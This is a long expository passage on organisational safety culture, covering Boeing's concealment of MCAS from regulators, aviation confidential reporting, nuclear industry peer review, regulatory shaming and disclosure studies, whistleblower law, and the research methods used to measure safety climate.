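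In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. Around the same time, engineers extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Forkner discovered the change in a simulator that November. He messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators, but did not correct what he had told the FAA group that decided on training. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing also argued to regulators that the system had already performed well on a military tanker, but did not tell pilots about important differences between the two versions, such as the fact that the tanker's version compared two sensors.

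Knowledge within Boeing was scattered too. The programme's chief engineer told the House committee that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it depended on a single sensor. This structural secrecy probably made deliberate concealment easier. Forkner could withhold what he had learned partly because the FAA's training specialists did not routinely hear from the engineers who had changed the software.

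After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reminded pilots of an existing procedure for a tail that moves on its own, and a few days later it told airlines about MCAS by name. In November 2018 it said publicly that the MAX was as safe as any aircraft that had ever flown. The Securities and Exchange Commission later said that an internal review had already found that MCAS was a safety issue that needed fixing. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle the commission's case, without admitting or denying its findings.

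Boeing maintained that it had not hidden MCAS from the FAA as a whole. It said it had briefed the agency several times on the final version and FAA staff had seen MCAS work at low speed during test flights. It also expected trained pilots to treat a failure as they would any other unwanted movement of the tail. Forkner's lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had kept information from him and that prosecutors had made him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud.

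How far up the deception went is still in dispute. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group, but the agreement stated that senior managers had not facilitated this. The House committee gave more weight to pressure from senior management. Both accounts can be right, because when executives promise customers an aircraft that needs no simulator training, employees who expect to suffer for telling the truth may mislead a regulator without being asked.

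That agreement let Boeing avoid prosecution if it paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the terms. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department asked him to drop the charge under a new agreement. Boeing would pay a $243.6 million fine, put $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). O'Connor approved the dismissal that November because he believed he had no power to refuse it, although he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

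Thirty-one families appealed, arguing that prosecutors had shut them out of the negotiations (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). Prosecutors replied that they had sought the families' views for years and that a jury might have acquitted the company. Boeing's lawyer said the company deeply regretted the crashes and that more than 60 other families supported the deal (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). The appeals court ruled against the families in March 2026. It also refused to rehear the case, Curley reported in May (*5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Lawsuits for compensation continued separately, and that August a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family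 $29M For Boeing Crash*).

O'Connor had earlier found that the 346 people would not have died if Boeing had told the FAA the truth. He reasoned that the agency would have required better training and the pilots would then have known how to respond. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew who had never heard of MCAS faced the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. Their flight suggests that the right response could save an aircraft, but that a crew might need luck to find it.

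The Ethiopian crash makes O'Connor's conclusion less certain. By then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and how to respond to it, and the crew did switch off the motor. They were flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand, and when they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. American accident investigators thought the crew had also made mistakes, such as leaving the engines at high power. Simulator training might have prepared them better than a bulletin did, but one faulty sensor should not have been able to put them in that position.

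In December 2018, between the crashes, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Before allowing the MAX back into service in November 2020, the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and act only once each time the nose rose too high. It also required pilots to train in a simulator.

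## What brings bad news into the open

The day before a faulty Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, a different crew landed it safely, but their entry in the aircraft's log described only part of what had happened. They left out that the tail had kept moving on its own and that they had switched off its motor, so the next crew took off without knowing that switching off the motor had worked. Regulators and companies have tried to get such information to the people who need it, mainly through confidential reporting, peer review, compulsory publication and legal protection for employees who disclose danger or wrongdoing (whistleblowers).

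### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. *Secret is safe*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, adds that United had reported the incident and that the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

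The FAA launched a reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that pilots would not readily trust an agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and accepts reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else who sees a hazard.

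Every report form has a strip with the sender's name on it. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read each report within five working days and may phone the sender with questions. They then remove all identifying details, return the strip to the sender as a receipt and eventually destroy the original report. The public database contains the anonymous versions, many of them set at a fictional Airport ZZZ.

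If a report describes a continuing hazard, the analysts alert whoever can fix it. In 2023 they passed on a report about a navigation beacon where aircraft sometimes circle while waiting. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the circle, and the FAA replied that it would correct them.

Senders have two kinds of protection, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. First, the FAA does not ask NASA for the reports and may not use them to punish anyone, except those about crimes and accidents, which NASA forwards with the name attached. Second, the FAA may learn of the mistake in another way, for example from a controller. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the sender or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

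- the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate";
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the sender in violation in the previous five years;
- the sender can prove that he or she reported to NASA within 10 days.

The strip that NASA returns is the proof. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report any mistake that somebody else might have noticed. NASA depends more on their goodwill to learn of mistakes that nobody else could have seen.

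These conditions are an example of just culture, a rule under which people can report honest errors without punishment but can still be punished for reckless conduct. It is often hard to tell the two apart. In 1979 a Western Airlines captain landed a Boeing 737 at Buffalo, Wyoming, instead of his destination, Sheridan. He had reported the mistake to NASA, but the FAA suspended his licence anyway, and in *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982) a federal appeals court agreed that the waiver did not cover him. The judges reasoned that someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee acts inadvertently, but someone who puts the cup on the very edge of a table has made a choice, even if he doesn't want it to fall. By the same reasoning, the waiver covers a pilot who misreads his altimeter but not one who chooses not to look at it.

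That line is reasonable, but it leaves out some very useful reports. Suppose a captain writes that everybody at her airline skips a certain check because it has never found anything. She is describing the normalisation of deviance while it is still happening, and also admitting to a deliberate violation. The FAA could not use her report against her, but if it heard about the skipped checks from someone else, the waiver would not protect her licence.

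Luck matters too, because the waiver does not apply to accidents. If two pilots misread the same clearance and one hits a mountain, only the other can escape a penalty, even if both survive. After a crash, investigators need to know who was flying, which is a good reason to pass on the pilot's name but a weaker one for treating the two errors differently.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The monthly average in 2025 was 11,000, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. By April 2026, the total had passed 2.3 million. More than half of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026 came from airline and air-taxi pilots, and only 260 came from mechanics. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports.

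NASA called the growth in reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", as AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reported. But part of the growth was a recovery from the pandemic, when reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020. When reports to a separate programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation fell in 2025, the foundation warned that employees might simply be taking part less.

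The system's main weakness is that NASA cannot make anyone act on an alert. Anonymity also makes follow-up difficult, because once the analysts have returned the strip, an airport manager who doubts a report cannot question the person who wrote it. NASA credits the reports with contributing to several safety rules but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents they have prevented.

### Peer review in nuclear power

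In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, partly because the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that other operators might make the same mistake. The company had still not warned its customers when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake in March 1979.

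The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' executives, who believed that another serious accident at any American plant could end the industry, so each had a direct interest in how well the others ran their reactors.

INPO collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and tells every plant about the important ones. It also inspects plants, now roughly every two years. The inspection team includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities and spends about two weeks watching people work and asking them questions. INPO then gives the utility's chief executive a report and a rating from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't make either public, so employees can tell the team about a botched repair without expecting to read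 about it in a newspaper or hear it quoted in court.

The chief executives do learn one another's ratings. Rees describes a private annual meeting where INPO's president showed them the results with each company named. Executives with the best ratings were congratulated, while those with the worst had to sit among colleagues whose businesses they were putting at risk.

The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also considers these ratings when it sets premiums, and it requires its members to belong to INPO. Outsiders with money at stake seem to value this kind of judgement. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Decker and Rauhut which found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly look at how nuclear operators govern themselves, not only at whether they meet the minimum rules.

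Peer pressure works badly on executives who don't care what their peers think. INPO criticised Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO wrote a damning letter about the company's top management, and the president and chairman left in 1988. Rees thought that INPO owed much of its influence to the NRC, because a utility that ignored its peers could expect harsher treatment from the government.

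The chemical industry's experience supports him. After the Bhopal disaster, the industry started its own programme, Responsible Care, whose members in the early years faced no outside audits and no real penalty for falling short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than similar companies that had not joined.

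American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the 1990s than when INPO began. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody has found a convincing way to separate the two effects.

INPO hears about more problems because it promises not to tell the public. The public therefore knows less about the plants than it would if INPO's reports were open, but it may be safer. People disagree about how far this justifies the secrecy. In 1984 a group linked to the consumer organisation Public Citizen asked the NRC for reports that INPO had voluntarily given it. In the resulting case, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep the reports confidential, partly on the grounds that companies would otherwise stop handing over such information.

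The drawback of this became clearer at Davis-Besse, the plant with the 1977 near miss. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches (15 cm) of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The damage had been growing for years, during which both the NRC and INPO visited the plant. Local residents could read the NRC's inspection reports and ask why its inspectors had missed the leak, but they had no similar way to hold INPO to account.

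INPO could publish each plant's overall rating and keep the interviews secret. Neighbours would then know if their plant was among the worst in the country, and employees would not have to worry about being quoted. The objection is that executives would contest a public rating by coaching their staff and sending lawyers to meet the inspection team, and that INPO might soften its judgements to avoid causing a panic. Both the benefits and the harms seem likely, and the case for publishing depends on which would be larger.

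### Press releases and financial reports

Researchers can measure the effect of publication better than that of confidential reporting, because governments sometimes introduce publication through a rule that affects some companies and not others. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, did this in May 2009, when it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest. Together with its state counterparts, OSHA carried out only 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1 per cent of the 8 million workplaces under its rules.

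Local papers often printed the news. That April, OSHA announced penalties of $73,275 against a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, under a version of the policy that some regions already followed. The Gainesville Times ran the story the same day.

The economist Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold to measure the effect of the press releases. OSHA had not made the threshold public, so employers had no reason to negotiate a penalty down to $39,000. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below the threshold should therefore have been much alike, apart from the publicity. Johnson looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km, where managers were most likely to have seen the story.

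Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per visit near workplaces just above the threshold than near those just below it. OSHA did not follow its own rule strictly, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of a press release, about 1.7 fewer violations. That is 73 per cent below the average of 2.3 without one.

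That estimate is imprecise. Given the standard error in Johnson's online appendix, the true fall could be anything from about a fifth of violations to all of them. The effect shrank with distance. Among all workplaces in the sector within 50 km, a press release reduced violations by about 30 per cent.

Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. In a 2017 draft, Johnson had estimated 40 or more, but counted only workplaces within 5 km and said the figure was an underestimate for that reason. The later figure is probably higher because it covers a larger area.

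The draft also covers injuries. In the three years after a penalty just above the threshold, nearby workplaces had 47 per cent fewer inspections prompted by a death or by the hospitalisation of at least three workers. That is encouraging, because such events are more serious than most recorded injuries. But they were so rare that a typical group of neighbouring workplaces had no such inspection in three years, and a few more or fewer accidents could have changed the result.

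Employers seem to have reacted to the publicity more than to the risk of a fine. Violations of other rules fell just as much as violations of those in the press release. If managers had only concluded that OSHA was cracking down on, say, missing guardrails, they would mainly have put up guardrails. Company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared the press release more than the penalty, according to Duke University, Johnson's employer. Duke also reported that Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after a press release about the supplier.

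Workers appear to have mattered most. Press releases greatly reduced violations at workplaces within 10 km where unions were strong, but Johnson found no measurable effect where unions were weak. He concluded that publicity helps when employees have enough bargaining power to demand changes or punish their employer for refusing. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) points out that unions and local newspapers have been declining, so the same policy might achieve less today.

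Johnson's evidence about the companies named in the press releases is weaker. These companies had fewer violations afterwards, but the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero when he left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents.

The second study concerns mines. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which was mainly about banks but also required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already look up these records on a government website, so *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could test whether it matters where information appears, even when none of it is new.

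Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* describes a study that compared mines owned by registered companies with other mines. After the disclosure rule took effect, inspectors issued about 11 per cent fewer citations per hour of inspection at the registered companies' mines, relative to the rest, and injuries fell by 13 per cent. Productivity also fell, which makes it less likely that owners had merely stopped recording injuries, since that would not have reduced output.

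*Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, found that a company's share price fell by 0.39 per cent on average when the company disclosed an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues to clear miners out of a dangerous area. That is $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion. Investors had apparently not seen this information on the government's website. Mutual funds' response also suggested that the reports had made investors more aware of safety.

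Registered companies differ from other mine owners in ways that could have affected the result. Many are large, and the owner of Upper Big Branch was listed on the stock exchange. Inspectors and managers may therefore have paid more attention to such companies after the explosion, regardless of what their financial reports contained. The drop in injuries also does not show that another explosion had become less likely.

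Both studies show that companies respond when facts about them reach people who can punish them. In both, however, government inspectors had collected many of those facts. Neither rule would have revealed a hazard that inspectors had not found, and publicity gives managers an extra reason to hide hazards from inspectors.

### Protecting whistleblowers

In 2000, an inspector wrote to the Japanese government about hidden cracks at Fukushima Daiichi, and the regulator gave his name to TEPCO. American law gives employees a claim against a company that punishes them for reporting problems, so their protection doesn't depend on staying anonymous. Congress passed such a law for the nuclear industry in 1978 and another, known as AIR21, for aviation in 2000.

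The nuclear and aviation whistleblower protections work in much the same way. An employee who loses a job, a promotion or pay after raising a safety concern can complain to OSHA, within 180 days in the nuclear industry and 90 in aviation. The employee has to show that raising the concern contributed to the employer's decision, even if it wasn't the main reason. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. If it can't, the government can order it to reinstate the employee with back pay and compensation. Either side can appeal to an administrative judge. A nuclear worker who has waited a year for a final decision can also take the case to federal court.

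OSHA deals only with the retaliation. The safety concern goes to the NRC or the FAA, which decides whether it has merit. An employee who reports a faulty pump can therefore win his job back while the pump stays in service, or lose his retaliation case even though the regulator orders a new pump.

Both laws began with large gaps. In 1984 a federal appeals court held that the nuclear law did not cover an inspector who had complained only to his own company. The ruling left workers unprotected when they first raised a concern internally, as most employers ask them to do. Congress extended the law to internal complaints in 1992. AIR21 covered airlines and their contractors from the start, but Congress did not clearly extend it to aircraft manufacturers until 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes.

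Most people who complain of retaliation do not win. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined cases under all the whistleblower laws that OSHA then enforced. It found that employees had obtained a favourable outcome in 21 per cent of the investigations that ended in the 2007 financial year, nearly always through a settlement. Some of the other claims were presumably weak, so this figure does not show how often OSHA reached the wrong decision.

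A long delay can discourage whistleblowers as much as losing a case can. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing's factory in South Carolina, filed a complaint under AIR21 in January 2017, alleging that the company had punished him for reporting defects. Boeing denied this. The case was still unresolved when he died in March 2024, in a week when lawyers were taking his testimony.

Nobody knows how often employers retaliate against whistleblowers, because some employees never report it and others wrongly blame it for their dismissal. The best-known figure is from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010), which found that 82 per cent of the employees named as having exposed large frauds said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

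Fear of losing income seems to keep people silent. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that employees complained to OSHA more often after their states raised unemployment benefits. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, set out to study whether OSHA's press releases also encourage people to come forward, which was still an open question when they began.

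A whistleblower who keeps his job still needs someone to act on his warning. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, found that the company's Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut was moving hot fuel into a storage pool sooner than its safety analysis allowed. He argued with his managers for more than a year before going to the NRC, and then learned that NRC staff had known about the practice for years. The law gave him a claim against his employer but could not make the NRC act. A Time magazine cover story about him in March 1996 did. By the end of that month all three reactors at the site had stopped, and Millstone 1 never restarted. In October the NRC ordered the company to bring in outsiders to oversee how it treated employees who raised concerns.

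### Which arrangement suits which obstacle

Confidential reporting is the natural remedy when people fear punishment for their own mistakes. It works best for hazards that recur, such as a confusing chart, because a warning that arrives a week later is still useful. It would have done little for Rodney Rocha, who needed pictures of Columbia's wing within days and therefore needed a manager with the authority to get them and a duty to listen to him.

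When people fail to share what they learn, the choice between promising them anonymity and promising to keep the discussion inside the industry depends partly on the industry's size. NASA can keep a pilot's identity secret because there are thousands of other pilots. The United States has only about a hundred reactors, and an engineer who read an anonymous account of an unusual valve failure could probably guess which plant it came from, so a promise to keep the discussion inside the industry is more realistic for nuclear power. Under such a promise, engineers might have told other Soviet plants the real cause of the 1975 Leningrad accident, but only if the ministry that suppressed it had let them visit one another.

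Publishing safety information helps when a company knows about a hazard but has too little reason to fix it. The information has to be something an outsider can check. An inspector can verify a missing guardrail or an overdue pipe inspection, but a refinery that had to publish its number of leaks could report fewer by looking for them less. For matters that take expert judgement, such as whether operators are alert at night, a frank rating from peers is probably more accurate than any number a company would publish. The rating also has to have consequences for the company's executives, such as higher insurance premiums.

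None of these helps much when leaders themselves are hiding the hazard. They can withhold records that peer reviewers need and leave a known danger out of a published report. Confidential reporting can even shelter them, because NASA removes the identities of the sender and everyone named in a report. Someone inside then has to go to an outsider who can demand documents and shut the operation down. The Soviet regulator in 1986 was too weak to do this, and Japan's betrayed its informant. Legal protection for the employee does little good unless the office that receives the complaint is independent of the company and able to overrule it.

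An organisation can use several of these arrangements at once if it keeps them separate. A mechanic who reports his own mistake in confidence and later reads about it in a press release about his employer is unlikely to report the next one.

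## How researchers study safety culture and what they can show

Researchers study safety culture by reading accident reports, observing organisations that rarely fail, surveying employees, and analysing statistics on injuries and violations. They can't run an experiment that puts careless executives in charge of some refineries to see whether more explosions follow. The records they use also have gaps, for example when a mechanic doesn't report a mistake. The methods go wrong in different ways, so a claim is more believable when several of them support it.

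### Accident inquiries and fieldwork

Official inquiries can obtain evidence that academics cannot. The Columbia board had NASA's emails and meeting recordings, and the Rogers Commission questioned managers under oath. Such evidence shows in detail who knew what and when.

But investigators already know the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each outcome had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 per cent, while those who had read that Britain won gave it about 57 per cent. Similarly, an old memo about a cracked pipe looks far more important to an investigator than it did to a manager who received twenty others that week.

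Investigators also tend to find the causes they have learned to look for. The Columbia board recruited Diane Vaughan, who helped write its chapter comparing the accident with Challenger. Her knowledge probably improved the report, but her involvement means the board's agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation of it.

Perrow's objection that investigators examine only systems that failed is more serious. Suppose inquiries find heavy schedule pressure at 18 out of 20 companies that had a disaster. If 90 per cent of companies that never had a disaster are under the same pressure, the pressure doesn't explain why only some companies had disasters. Lists of lessons from past disasters, such as the one Kroll and colleagues compiled for AI developers, have the same problem because they show which conditions preceded disasters but not how often those conditions do no harm.

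The Berkeley researchers avoided this problem by studying organisations that seldom fail. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts went to sea on US Navy aircraft carriers. They found that when flying got busy, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. His superiors diverted the aircraft already in the air, had the crew search the deck, and commended him the next day.

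This kind of fieldwork can reveal habits that never appear in written procedures. But it requires the organisation's permission, and an organisation with something to hide is less likely to give it. The researchers also couldn't tell what would have happened if the Navy had punished the seaman. Carriers have large crews, train constantly and don't need to make a profit, any of which could explain their safety record.

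### Asking employees

Dov Zohar, an Israeli psychologist, published the first widely used safety climate questionnaire in 1980. He searched earlier research for features that distinguished companies with few accidents from those with many, such as the safety officer's status. He turned these into statements that workers could agree or disagree with, and kept 40 of them. He tried the questionnaire at 20 industrial companies in Israel. Workers at the same company tended to give similar answers, which mattered because a climate is supposed to be shared. Inspectors also tended to judge safety programmes more effective at companies with higher scores. Workers' views of their managers' attitude to safety were among the most important parts of the score.

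Zohar compared workers' opinions with inspectors' opinions, and both groups might have been impressed by the same posters and committees. Later researchers compared safety climate scores with injuries. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of many of these studies statistically, in a meta-analysis. It separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted injuries before it.

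Work groups and whole sites with better climates tended to have fewer later injuries, with a correlation of −0.24 across 11 results. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 58 out of 100 groups with an above-average climate would have fewer injuries than average, compared with 42 out of 100 with a below-average climate. This difference is too small to judge any single plant by its climate.

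The correlation between climate and earlier injuries was slightly stronger, at −0.29. Employees who have just seen a colleague get hurt may well think less of their employer's commitment to safety, so part of the correlation probably reflects the effect of injuries on climate. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation with later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the setting. Employees' views of managers' commitment to safety had the most consistent correlation with later injuries, at −0.30, with a range of −0.41 to −0.18.

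Researchers don't agree on what to ask employees about safety climate. Kines and colleagues (2011) noted that earlier work had largely failed to find a common set of factors behind the questionnaires. Some questionnaires include a question about how dangerous the employee's job is. Roofers will call their work dangerous even if their managers are excellent, and they will also have more injuries than clerks, so including this question makes safety climate look more important than it is.

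Comparing companies in different industries causes a similar error. *The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (2006) covers 33 companies, and those with a better safety climate had lower injury rates. The relationship disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how hazardous each industry was. They cautioned that the adjustment might have removed part of a real effect, and that 33 companies might be too few to detect the rest.

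An experiment can show which way cause and effect run, at least for minor injuries. In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (2002), Zohar reported giving some supervisors weekly figures on how often their workers recalled talking with them about safety. Their superiors saw the same figures and used them to make clear that safety came first. The supervisors who received the figures began to discuss safety more often, while those in the comparison groups did not. More of their workers wore earplugs, and minor injuries fell. The results support the idea that managers' priorities affect safety, but the experiment dealt with front-line supervisors and minor injuries.

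### A survey of American nuclear plants

The most useful survey of a high-hazard industry covers almost every nuclear plant in the United States. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used answers from 2,876 employees at 63 sites, collected in the summer of 2010. The researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, and 48 per cent responded. Employees rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7. The researchers compared each site's average rating with its performance in 2010 and 2011.

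| Measure of performance | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Inspection findings that inspectors linked to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Accidents that injured staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

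An asterisk marks a correlation that would be unlikely to arise by chance alone. The researchers compared 11 measures with the overall score in each of the two years, and 13 of the 22 correlations have an asterisk. Chance would produce about one, so it can't explain the whole pattern.

It is harder to say which came first. The 2010 figures cover the whole year, including months before the survey, and staff may have rated a plant lower because it had just had two emergency shutdowns. The 2011 figures avoid this problem, but worn-out equipment could both demoralise a plant's staff one year and cause more shutdowns the next. The study did not adjust the 2011 results for each plant's 2010 performance. Morrow and colleagues said that one survey could not establish a cause.

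The inspection findings are weaker evidence than the emergency shutdowns because they partly reflect an inspector's opinion of the plant's culture, while whether a shutdown happened is a matter of fact. The plants' injury rates did not correlate significantly with the overall score in either year. This fits what happened at Texas City, where injuries fell while process safety got worse.

One finding relevant to secrecy is that sites whose employees were less inclined to question things had more staff complaints to the NRC, both in the same year (−0.41) and in the next (−0.48). The researchers suggested that employees go to the regulator when they have lost confidence in their own plant's process for fixing problems. If so, a plant where people rarely speak up internally may have more of its problems reported to the regulator.

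The survey data belong to INPO, the industry's own body, so outsiders who want to check the analysis need its co-operation, and INPO has an interest in the result. One of the three researchers worked at INPO and the other two worked for the NRC.

### Injuries that nobody reports

Researchers who use injury statistics have more data than those who study disasters, but the counts are incomplete. Washington State University's *Accident under reporting and safety climate* explains that employees may not report an injury to their employer, or the employer may not report it to the authorities.

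*Organizational injury rate underreporting* (2008), by the psychologist Tahira Probst and her colleagues Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti, compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors at a large construction site with medical records from an insurance scheme that covered all of them. The logs showed 3.11 injuries per 100 workers. The medical records showed another 10.90 per 100 that the contractors should have logged but did not.

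Contractors with a poor safety climate left 81 per cent of their injuries unrecorded, compared with 47 per cent for those with a good one. At those rates, if two contractors each logged 3 injuries per 100 workers, the one with the poor climate would have had about 16 and the one with the good climate about 6.

Employees also keep injuries from their employers. *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?* (Probst and Graso, 2013) found that employees who felt under heavy production pressure had more accidents and reported fewer of them. *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement* (Probst, 2015) surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organisations and found that how supervisors enforced safety rules predicted how many accidents employees left unreported. These studies rely on employees remembering their accidents and admitting that they didn't report them. In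 a survey described in Safety+Health's *What keeps construction workers from reporting injuries?*, 27 per cent of 135 construction workers admitted not reporting an injury. Some had feared losing an incentive prize or not being hired again.

Serious injuries also go unrecorded. In Washington State, according to research published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the official survey missed 31 to 39 per cent of eligible compensation claims for lost working time each year from 2002 to 2011. Deaths are much harder to leave out, so EUROGIP's *Under reporting of accidents at work in Europe* (2023) uses the number of deaths to estimate how many lesser accidents a country should have recorded. The method assumes that the ratio of deaths to lesser accidents is stable, which may not hold if countries have different mixes of industries.

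Under-reporting can make a study understate an effect as well as exaggerate it. If companies under pressure hide more injuries, a study that still finds more recorded injuries at those companies has probably underestimated the effect. This makes the studies of financial pressure more convincing, including Charles, Johnson and colleagues' *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (2025), which found that injuries at American metal mines rose when world metal prices did. Under-reporting is more likely to mislead researchers when recorded injuries fall after a company introduces a bonus or a penalty, because the fall may reflect less reporting.

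### Scott Sagan's test of two theories

Normal accident theorists and high-reliability theorists disagree about what safeguards can achieve. The high-reliability group at Berkeley thought that backup systems, constant training and leaders who put safety first help explain why some organisations do dangerous work so safely. Perrow, a normal accident theorist, thought that a backup also makes a system more complicated and so adds new ways for it to fail.

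Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley group, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no weapon had ever detonated by accident. Sagan read declassified documents and interviewed former officers to find out how close the military had come to an accidental detonation.

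He found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the order to take off instead. Pilots were starting down the runway in nuclear-armed interceptors when an officer drove out and flashed his car's lights to stop them.

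Another case supports Perrow's point about backups. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. It had been circling to monitor the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a breakdown from a Soviet attack if the radar went silent. If the bomber had hit the base, it and the radar would have gone silent together, as they might in an attack.

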